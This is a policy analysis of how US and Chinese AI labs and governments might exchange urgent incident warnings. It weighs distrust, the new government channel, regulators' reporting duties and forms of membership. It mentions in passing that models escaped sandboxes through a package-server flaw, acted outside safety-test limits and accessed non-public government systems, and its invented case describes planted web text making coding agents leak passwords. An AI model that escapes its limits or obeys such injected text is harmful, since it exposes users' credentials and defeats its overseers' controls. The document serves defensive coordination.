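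American lab leaders have given Beijing reasons to be suspicious. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety. The same essay asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". From Beijing's point of view, this request for help is hard to reconcile with restrictions that would reduce China's ability to compete.

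Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry warned of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chinese experts interviewed in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) argued that Americans who want a slowdown and those who oppose one both aim to contain China. Other analysts, in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), suspected the companies of a commercial motive, protecting their dominance, and noted that they were still expanding their computing power and preparing to sell shares.

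Most of these views come from ministries, state media and the scholars they choose to interview, so they reveal little about what engineers at Chinese labs think. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates one exception, a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu. He wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and writes, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that." He worries that a few companies will control the technology. That worry gives him no reason to ignore a warning from one of them about a flaw in DeepSeek's software.

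The suspicion also predates the current dispute. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes a view among some Chinese observers that the United States seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly partly for this reason. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

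These objections concern limits on what China may build. China says safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and most warnings create no barrier. A warning that a software package is stealing passwords doesn't require DeepSeek to give anything up. A warning about a dangerous capability is different, because the sensible response may be to delay a release. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its own tests, but if OpenAI had urged it to hold the model back in August, Zhipu might well have suspected a commercial motive.

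### What a Chinese lab might fear from a warning

A Chinese lab that reports its own accident to an American one has to consider that the report may also reach the US government. American labs work closely with their government. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic told the authorities about the 2025 hacking campaign, and it says it also shares technical signs of distillation with them. Chinese security officials already see AI as a weapon. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of State Security, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran.

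A report could also hurt the company that sends it. In February, Anthropic announced its findings on distillation and used them in the same post to argue for chip controls. A Chinese developer that admitted its agents had broken into an American website could expect someone in Washington to cite the admission as a reason for sanctions. That gives Chinese labs a reason to keep quiet about their own unfixed flaws and worst accidents, much as American labs have reason to keep theirs from Beijing. The risk wouldn't stop Chinese labs from reporting a flaw in someone else's public dataset, or from receiving warnings.

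Chinese developers might also fear that an American rival would invent a danger to waste their time. No leading Chinese developer seems to have said so publicly, but the fear is plausible. In September the three US agencies advised American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful to the copier. An engineer at one of the six accused companies would reasonably wonder whether a warning from an American company might be altered too.

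Suspicion matters less when the recipient can easily check the warning. Moonshot can test a suspected attack on Kimi in a few minutes, and any lab can search its training data for a poisoned file or its logs for a gang's addresses. If the warning turns out to be false, the sender loses its credibility, while the lab has only wasted an afternoon checking it. A claim that models become dangerous at a certain level of ability is much harder for a lab to check before its own model reaches that level. American labs would face the same difficulty if a Chinese rival sent them such a claim.

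### Does trust have to come first?

The case for building trust first is strongest when labs exchange information regularly. The Frontier Model Forum calls information sharing "heavily trust-dependent" and says its value erodes quickly when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. A Chinese member would give the others reason to fear all three, and it would have similar fears. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok something similar about the official talks in September: "The substance will come only after mutual trust is built." He thinks China sees an American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem, but he still expects some cooperation on common interests.

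Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, by contrast, thinks shared vulnerabilities are reason enough for a notification system. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he separates competition over chips, computing power and models from shared risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control over agents. Under his fairly modest proposals, the two sides would each name the departments responsible, agree which incidents require notice, and have officials and technical experts meet regularly. His colleague Zhou Bo also wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other.

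Chen and Sun disagree less than it appears. Chen was talking about a broad negotiation that might later cover AI weapons and distillation, where each side would have to rely on promises it can't easily verify. Sun was talking about notices of particular incidents. Some American sceptics accept the same distinction. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes binding commitments but supports crisis channels, since neither side has to limit its own progress to use one. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that a formal agreement may be nearly impossible, and that the two presidents need only acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

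Sun has the better argument for urgent warnings. Distrust can make them more necessary, because a suspicious rival is more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But a shared vulnerability doesn't make an explanation believable. A hacker can also claim that an intrusion was an accident, so a lab whose agents had broken into a foreign company would have to send details the victim could check against its own records, such as server addresses and the times of the agents' actions.

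Sun's argument is also about governments, and companies may need a further reason to take part. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the notification system would be easy to achieve but questioned whether the two sides would use it well. He added that it had no role for the private sector and that companies on both sides would keep competing for an advantage. Anthropic might gladly tell Moonshot about a poisoned dataset if doing so took no effort. It is less likely to spend a week making a sensitive warning safe to share with a company it accuses of copying Claude, unless its own customers are also at risk.

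## Can the US–China government channel do the job instead?

If Anthropic doesn't want to write to Moonshot, it could ask the US government to pass a warning to the Chinese government. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by early December neither government seems to have announced that it was working. Through this channel, a government could explain better than any company that an intrusion that looks like an attack was an accident. But it is a poor way to get technical warnings from one lab to another, because officials on both sides would have to understand the message, agree to pass it on and find someone who could act on it.

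### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said their governments would hold talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Preparations took most of the summer. Asia Times reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. Chinese commentators thought the Americans wanted talks out of fear that China was getting ahead.

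The Americans made the first public proposal for an alert system. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that the US trade representative kept chip controls out of the talks. Nikkei had reported earlier that the Americans also meant to ask labs on both sides to share threat information. That would have given companies a role, but the agreement doesn't mention such sharing.

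The White House announced the agreement on 25 September and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The two terms probably mean the same thing here. Neither text defines an incident, so using the same term would not have done much to clarify what the channel covers.

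The details were apparently meant to come later. A Chinese source close to the negotiations said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to work on specific problems in November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. On 10 November Bessent said in a New York speech that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents as something already agreed.

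Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), doesn't mention the incident channel. In a longer Chinese-language version, Trump names "super intelligence" alongside farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation. The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. The report of his interview, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention the channel either.

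It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' remarks in Shenzhen as the exchange, but it seems at least as likely that the meeting was delayed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be an obvious occasion to announce something.

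### What an alert would involve

Nobody has said publicly what would trigger an alert, who would staff the line or how fast the other side must reply. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* adds that the public statements don't cover what either side should do after an alert. The statements also don't give companies any right to send or receive alerts, and Bessent described a line between governments.

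The threshold for reporting matters most. If only national security events count, the channel would miss the false police tip in Philadelphia and the unfinished visa applications. OpenAI disclosed a harder case, in which a model in training got into non-public parts of an Australian government Medicare statistics service in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might well have called the incident a national security event, while Washington might have considered it a harmless mistake that didn't need reporting. If each side applies its own threshold, the side whose lab caused the incident decides whether the other hears about it.

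The two governments may also want different kinds of arrangement. 玉渊谭天 wants rules on which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Bessent presented the channel as a means of communication, not a treaty. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the September agreement has no enforcement or verification. She compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that rivals take to be more transparent to each other and less likely to escalate by accident. This comparison seems right, and it suggests modest hopes for the agreement, since a voluntary measure can help a government that wants to explain itself but can't compel an unwilling one.

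### The missing companies

The usual model for such a line is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers set up under a 1987 US–Soviet agreement. Washington and Moscow each run one, and they can send each other short, formatted notices at any hour, mainly about arms control treaties. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, thinks the format has merits, partly because agreeing on it would force both governments to sort out technical and organisational questions.

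Her main objection is that the nuclear centres work because a government reports on its own missiles. In AI, private companies hold the information, and several of the recent hacking incidents became known only when companies reported them. She argues that a line between governments is pointless unless they also regulate the companies, and that it can distract from a developer's own failures.

Developers in both countries must now report many incidents to their own authorities, but these duties mostly move information up to governments. A US official who learned from Beijing that an attack works on Claude would have good reason to tell Anthropic. But nothing in the agreement requires it, and nothing requires a Chinese official to tell Moonshot about an attack on Kimi.

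### Earlier lines between the two capitals

US–China hotlines have a poor record, especially when one side is angry. The two presidents got a direct line in 1998. In May 1999 an American aircraft on a NATO mission bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Bill Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take his call for about a week.

In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, US officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. The two defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kurt Campbell, Joe Biden's Asia adviser, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty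 room.

These failures were political, not technical. Chinese officials often can't speak for their government in a crisis until the leadership has settled its position, and silence can also express anger. Neither problem should hold up a routine notice about a poisoned dataset, but both would arise if an American AI agent got inside a Chinese power company's network, which is the kind of incident where the line would matter most.

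Agreements on cyber and AI matters have a mixed history too. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that each side would respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity, with a hotline for cases that stalled. The regular ministerial meetings supporting this arrangement seem to have stopped after 2017. Fudan University's analysis traces the official AI talks to a November 2023 summit in San Francisco. The only full session before this year, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. Just before the September summit, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* concluded that recent engagement had produced little but frustration, though it still favoured building channels now, before the risks get harder to ignore.

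Police cooperation has gone better. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against telephone and online fraud had produced results and could go further. For a warning about a fraud gang that moves from ChatGPT to DeepSeek, police contacts that already work might therefore be a better route than a new AI channel.

### The route from lab to lab

Suppose that in July OpenAI had wanted Moonshot to check whether its own agents could also escape through the flaw in JFrog's package server. A warning would have been useful, since the German Marshall Fund lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the limits of their safety tests that summer.

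To warn Moonshot through this channel, OpenAI would first have to explain the problem to the US government. Officials there would decide whether it met the threshold for telling China and whether any agency objected. Someone in Beijing would then translate the notice, work out which ministry should handle it and find the right person at Moonshot. If each of the three handovers took one day, Moonshot would hear on the third day. A question from its engineers would take another three days to reach OpenAI, and the answer three more, whereas two engineers with each other's contact details could do all of this in an afternoon.

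A warning sent through the government channel would probably lose much of its detail. An engineer needs the name and version of the software, the times, and a description of what the agent did. An official who doesn't know which of these matter, or worries that some are sensitive, is likely to send a summary saying that an AI agent escaped through a software server, and Moonshot couldn't do much with that.

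The United States and Russia worked around this problem in 2013, when they extended their nuclear centres to cyber incidents. The centres would carry formal notices, the two national response teams would exchange technical data directly, and a separate telephone line would connect senior officials in a crisis. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the cyber link to warn Moscow against interfering in the election. Since a line built for accident notices can also carry accusations, a lab might reasonably worry that its own report would arrive during a dispute.

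Each government also has reasons to keep what it learns secret or to exploit it. Intelligence agencies value unfixed flaws in foreign software, and a ministry may not want to embarrass a national champion. Former US officials argued that renewing the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a sensible reason for Americans to take part, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

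American officials do have some incentive to share warnings with China. Bessent says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. If so, a warning that helps a Chinese developer cut off those attackers also protects Americans. An official concerned mainly with the AI race might still prefer not to improve a rival's product.

### What only a government can do

A government can authorise a disclosure that a company could not lawfully make alone. The Commerce Department could license a warning to Zhipu, and Chinese ministries could presumably approve a message to foreigners about an unpublished flaw, which their rules would otherwise prohibit. For this to help in an emergency, both governments would have to decide in advance which kinds of disclosure to permit.

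A government can also vouch for its own intent. US and Chinese security experts warn in AsiaOne's September report that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network might leave officials only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. An email from OpenAI would not reach those officials in time, and they might not believe it, but a message from the White House would reach them if the line were staffed and answered.

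The White House would be believed only if it sent the same checkable details a company would. It could also offer to shut the agent down while the victim watches. It would need the lab's engineers on the phone to do either, so even the job that best suits officials depends on a company.

Lastly, a government can order a lab to act. Zhipu could dismiss a rival's advice to delay a release, but it could hardly dismiss an instruction from a Chinese ministry. The US Commerce Department's June order made Anthropic withdraw two models.

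The government channel and a line between companies would therefore serve different purposes. Abiri points out that notification helps only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare pre-release testing methods was a small step towards that.

### Regulators as a relay

A regulator that received reports from both American and Chinese developers could spot a common problem and warn everyone. The EU, California and New York each require developers to report serious incidents, or soon will. Their laws apply to Chinese companies to very different extents.

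| | EU AI Office | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Are Chinese developers covered? | Yes, if they put such a model on the EU market | No exemption, but the threshold is high | No exemption; the model needs a connection with the state |
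| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| May the regulator warn a foreign lab? | Not with confidential details; probably in general terms | The law names only American public bodies as recipients | Probably much as in California |

The EU is the most promising. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and the European Commission's guidelines say this includes publishing a model for download. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took about a third of that, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. This estimate uses V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, with the common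 rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. Newer Chinese models may exceed the threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model below it that is capable enough.

A developer of a designated model must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, even if it never signed the EU's code of practice. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission can demand information, impose fines and, if necessary, order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers give the Commission leverage over a company such as Alibaba, which wants European customers, but less over a lab that only posts its weights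 online.

The AI Office already hears about the right kind of incident, since OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. Passing the information on is harder because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential material. They may exchange such material with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and the EU doesn't appear to have one with China for AI. The provision doesn't cover exchanges with foreign companies. The AI Office could probably still publish a general alert, with the company's name and secrets removed, that Chinese labs could read. A report from a Chinese developer might conflict with China's ban on telling foreigners about unpublished flaws.

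California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It doesn't exempt foreign developers, but its training-compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and V3 reached only about 3% of it. The law defines critical incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This helps explain why Californian officials thought the Hugging Face breach didn't qualify. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to report, and collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou would be difficult.

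Reports in California go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may forward them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies. New York's law mostly resembles California's but has a shorter deadline, and it doesn't seem to offer a better route for sending reports abroad.

California state senator Jerry McNerney told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation with China may be slow and that California could start first, building trust and institutions that others could then adopt. A state can't make a binding agreement with a foreign power without the consent of Congress, but California has signed non-binding ones with Chinese partners on climate. It could also publish alerts that labs anywhere can use. Such alerts would go further than SB 53, which for now requires an anonymized summary of incidents each year from 2027. Some incidents may be a year old by the time the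 summary appears.

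## What forms of participation could work?

A Chinese developer could hear about a flaw through public alerts like the ones California could issue. It could also join a warning community as a full member, join a limited tier that receives remedies and signs of attack but no working attacks, use a clearing house in a third country, or give foreign labs the name of a security engineer to call in an emergency. The developer would learn the most as a full member, but full membership also faces the greatest legal obstacles and distrust. Which of the other forms works best depends mainly on whether attackers already know about the flaw and whether anyone has fixed it.

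### The five forms

A full member would get everything the others get, including working attacks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a kind of conditional membership in July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted a US-led forum that would make AI technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". A Chinese company could qualify under that wording. The forum would set standards and assess risks, but urgent warnings don't seem to be part of the plan.

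In a limited tier, the Chinese company would get the addresses of malicious web pages, information about how attackers operate and advice on what to filter. Microsoft already treats Chinese security firms this way. Nobody seems to have proposed such a tier specifically for Chinese AI developers, but *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes similar limits on talks between governments. Officials would exchange good technical practice on shared problems, such as cyber threats and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models.

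Public bulletins require no membership. Labs already publish reports on some of their incidents, but they decide case by case what to disclose and when. After researchers revealed more misbehaviour by its agents, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard for revealing AI alignment*. The Frontier Model Forum also plans to distribute more safety tools to non-members. Chinese developers could presumably use these tools if the Forum made them public.

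A clearing house takes a report from whoever finds a flaw, works out which companies it affects and contacts each of them. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has coordinated responses to ordinary software flaws since 1988. It normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not the makers have a fix. An AI version that served both countries would need a host that neither distrusts too much. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council in September for a global alert system. But *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he put it last, after countries had agreed on easy things, such as a ban on making biological weapons with AI, and then built ways to verify each other's commitments. A clearing house that waited for those steps could be years away.

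The simplest form is a list of names and telephone numbers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information can fail to reach the people who need it when nobody has the job of receiving it, and a list would fix that with little effort. OpenAI has also supported a legal duty to contact victims. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says a developer should have to give prompt written notice when its model gets past another organisation's security during development or testing and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or data. That wording doesn't exclude Chinese victims, but the duty wouldn't help a Chinese lab that has the same flaw as the victim and hasn't been broken into.

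| Form | What the Chinese company gets | Who vets it | What happens after a leak | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | Everything, including working attacks | The existing members | They stop sending and may expel it, but the attack is already out | FIRST |
| Limited tier | Signs of attack and remedies | The community's staff, who also consider the law in its country | They reduce or end its access; the leak itself usually does little harm | Microsoft's entry tier |
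| Public bulletins | What everyone else gets | Nobody | Nothing, since the bulletin is public | Labs' own incident reports |
| Clearing house | Reports on its own products | The clearing house | The house cuts it off; if the house leaks, it may lose all its senders | CERT Coordination Center |
| Emergency contacts | Whatever the caller decides to say | Each lab separately | The caller stops calling | OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026 |

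### A warning from a European lab

An invented case shows how the five forms would work. On a Monday, a European lab finds that text planted on web pages makes coding agents reveal their users' passwords. Coding agents are programs that write and run software for a user, and they often hold the user's passwords and access keys. The attack works on agents from several American vendors, one of which built its agent on a Chinese open-weight model. It also works on the agent made by that model's Chinese developer. Nobody has used the attack yet, and the American vendors need until Thursday to block it.

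European export rules have an exception for vulnerability disclosure, so they would probably let the lab report this privately to the companies that have to fix it. Nobody is exploiting the flaw, so Europe's 24-hour reporting duty for product makers hasn't begun. China's two-day reporting duty probably begins as soon as the Chinese developer hears that its own agent gives away passwords.

| Form | What the Chinese developer learns, and when | Who else learns |
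|---|---|---|
| Full membership | The working attack, on Monday | All members on Monday; the Chinese industry ministry by Wednesday |
| Limited tier | That the flaw exists and how to reduce the damage, on Monday; more on Thursday | Full members get the attack on Monday; the ministry gets what the developer knows by Wednesday |
| Public bulletin | A general description, on Thursday at the earliest | Everyone at the same time, including criminals |
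| Clearing house | A report on its own agent, on Tuesday | Each affected vendor on Tuesday; the ministry by Thursday |
| Emergency contacts | Nothing, unless somebody starts using the attack | Only the companies the lab calls |

If the developer were a full member, the ministry could receive a technical description on Wednesday of an attack that would still work on American products until Thursday. A skilled reader might be able to reconstruct the planted text from that description. If the developer were Zhipu, the European lab could probably still send its own findings, but American members would need a licence to join most of the technical discussion.

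The limited tier reduces this risk without removing it. On Monday the Chinese developer would learn that web pages can make its agent leak passwords, and that it should keep passwords out of the agent's reach while it reads the web. The developer could follow that advice the same day without seeing the attack. But once its engineers know where to look, they might find a working version by Tuesday and could then include it in the report. Leaving out the attack would keep it secret from a competent lab for a day or two at most.

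Because a bulletin is public, American export rules don't restrict it. The Chinese developer would still have to report its own flaw to the ministry, but the report would contain little new information. Timing is the bigger problem, because if the lab publishes on Thursday, the large American vendors are safe while the Chinese developer is only starting its repairs. Its customers would be exposed for days, and so would users of the American agent built on its model, unless the agent's vendor had added its own filter.

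Public bulletins reach people whom no private list covers, such as unknown users of downloaded models. Maxwell reports that the Treasury and the White House science office have considered making American companies disclose publicly when they use Chinese models. The purpose is to limit reliance on Chinese AI, but the disclosures might also help the sender of a warning identify and contact some of those unknown users.

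Companies that host models for others belong on the same list. Maxwell describes a recent breach at Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, in which attackers used an access key exposed by Fireworks, an outside AI provider. They reached user data and sent a malicious version of a Claude Code extension to as many as 5,000 people. A warning about stolen passwords would miss businesses like Fireworks if it went only to companies that train models.

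The clearing house loses a day because its staff must reproduce the attack and identify the affected products, but it can give each vendor a separate report and negotiate one publication date with all of them. This works well when each product has its own flaw. Here the same text works on every agent, so a report that lets the Chinese developer test its own product also gives it an attack on everyone else's. The host country's law adds complications, and technical details from American vendors would still be subject to American export rules there.

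The emergency contacts wouldn't be needed on Monday. But if stolen passwords started to appear on Tuesday, the European lab could call the Chinese developer and ask it to turn off web browsing in its agent. The call would take ten minutes, and the lab wouldn't have to explain how the attack works.

### The same flaw found in China

If the Chinese developer finds the attack first, it must report the flaw in its own agent to the ministry within two days. After the Log4j case, it will probably do so before it writes to anyone abroad. The ministry therefore learns by that deadline whichever form of participation the developer uses, while foreign labs may learn later or not at all.

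Full membership loses most of its value when the Chinese developer is the one sending the warning. The ban on sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners would let it write only to the makers of affected agents, one by one, so any maker it didn't think of would get no warning. A limited tier has the same problem. If criminals had already planted the text, the developer could probably send members the addresses of the pages containing it, because the ban covers only vulnerabilities.

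The developer might not know which vendors to write to, because Anthropic's restrictions on Chinese customers keep it from testing Claude. It is also unclear whether the developer may describe its own agent's failure and ask Anthropic to check.

A foreign clearing house could do the testing, but it doesn't make any of the agents, so the developer isn't allowed to send it the details before publication. The developer could instead report to CNCERT/CC, China's national response centre, and ask it to alert its foreign partners. That would be lawful but slower, and officials would decide what to pass on. A public bulletin would have to wait for a fix unless the ministries approved earlier publication. A cautious company would wait until the slowest vendor had fixed its agent.

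Emergency contacts work best for warnings from Chinese developers to American labs. Chinese law permits an engineer at a Chinese developer to call OpenAI's security team about an attack on OpenAI's own agent. OpenAI could take the call without a licence, but it might need one to give a detailed reply to a caller from Zhipu.

In this example, a Chinese full member is sent the complete attack within hours of its discovery, but the member's own discovery reaches only the companies it already suspects are affected. Other members would notice the difference, and the Chinese member may seem to them to only collect information, even if it is willing to contribute.

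### When is another receiver worth the risk?

A sender can compare the good that one more receiver might do with the harm it might cause. Let *p* be the chance that telling the receiver prevents harm, *H* the amount of harm it would prevent, *q* the chance that the warning leaks through this receiver before the fix, and *A* the harm the leak would add. The sender should add the receiver if

*p × H > q × A*

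Both sets of numbers below are invented and measure harm in stolen accounts. In the first set, nobody is using the attack yet. Telling the Chinese developer everything on Monday has a 20% chance of preventing 20,000 thefts, so it would prevent 4,000 on average. There is also a 10% chance of a leak, which would add 100,000 thefts because the attack works on every vendor's agent. That averages 10,000 added thefts, more than the warning would prevent, so the lab shouldn't send the full warning.

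Removing the attack itself makes the warning worth sending. The Chinese developer would find it harder to test a repair, so the chance of preventing harm falls to 15%. But anyone who obtained a leaked warning would have to work out the attack, which reduces the added harm to 10,000 accounts. The expected benefit is 3,000 accounts and the expected added harm is 1,000. Sending the full warning on Thursday, when the American vendors have their fix, also works. It would have only a 12% chance of preventing the thefts, but the chance of a leak before the last repairs falls to 3%, and the added harm falls to 20,000 accounts because most users would already be safe.

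In the second set, criminals are already using the attack. A fast warning is much more likely to help, and a leak does less harm because the people most likely to misuse the information already have it.

| What the lab sends | Nobody is using the attack: benefit − cost | Criminals are using it: benefit − cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full details on Monday | 20% × 20,000 − 10% × 100,000 = −6,000 | 60% × 20,000 − 10% × 20,000 = +10,000 |
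| No attack details, on Monday | 15% × 20,000 − 10% × 10,000 = +2,000 | 45% × 20,000 − 10% × 2,000 = +8,800 |
| Full details on Thursday | 12% × 20,000 − 3% × 20,000 = +1,800 | 20% × 20,000 − 3% × 4,000 = +3,880 |

Delay therefore makes sense for a flaw that only the finder knows about, but it is very harmful once an attack is under way. In the second set, waiting until Thursday instead of sending everything on Monday leads to the loss of more than 6,000 additional accounts. Removing the details does much less harm than waiting, so there is good reason to send a brief warning first, even when the sender can't decide about the rest.

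The decision also depends heavily on trust. In the first set, full details would be worth sending on Monday if the chance of a leak were below 4%. With the attack removed, the warning would be worth sending if that chance were below 30%. If one person thought a Chinese company had a 2% chance of leaking a warning and another thought 10%, they would disagree about sending the full version, but both would send the shorter one.

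Mandatory reporting is harder to include in this calculation. If a report to the Chinese ministry counts as a leak, the chance of one is close to 100%, and in the first set even the shorter warning fails. But officials who learn of the flaw wouldn't steal 10,000 ordinary accounts. They might use it against a few carefully chosen targets, possibly doing much more harm. A sender should estimate that harm separately, and the estimate will vary widely with how much the sender distrusts Beijing.

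The sender also has to decide whose harm counts. An American lab that counts only harm to its own customers would leave out most users of the Chinese agent, and *H* might fall from 20,000 to a few hundred people who use American products built on the Chinese model. The test also treats each warning separately, so it leaves out the chance that a developer who receives a useful warning today will send one next year.

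### Who could stand in the middle?

Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, has the best contacts on both sides. Its delegation visited OpenAI in October, and Maxwell reports that on the same trip it also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. The visitors talked about Chinese safety research and whether the two countries could together slow the development of powerful systems. The American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. Maxwell also reports that Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions Concordia hosted.

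Those are policy conversations, and there is no public sign that Concordia has relayed a live warning. It could probably tell an American lab whom to call at Moonshot, which would save hours in an emergency. It would be a poor place to keep details of unpublished flaws, because it is subject to Chinese law and the Chinese government could demand them. Labs that used it would still have to follow the American export rules on Zhipu.

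The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists from China and the West in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since October 2023. In Venice in 2024, participants called on national AI safety authorities to prepare jointly for emergencies, including through incident reporting. Their agreement on which dangers matter could help define what deserves a warning. But the participants are mostly academics, who can't commit a company to anything, and a group that meets about once a year can't respond to incidents as they happen.

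Singapore is the most plausible host for a clearing house. It has good working relations with both governments, its own AI safety institute, and a national cyber agency with technical staff. In 2025 it hosted a conference where researchers from American and Chinese institutions agreed on priorities for safety research. However, its Cybersecurity Act lets officials demand information when they investigate a threat, so companies on both sides would want written limits on what the government could take from the clearing house.

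Other possible hosts look less neutral. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) lists Britain and Japan among the routes for cooperation, along with unofficial dialogues that include industry and technical experts. Both are close American allies. In November the United States and nine allies signed a declaration on securing the AI supply chain against China, and Beijing would probably distrust a clearing house in any signatory country. China's own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has the opposite problem, having launched in July with 29 countries but no major Western democracies, according to Roytburg.

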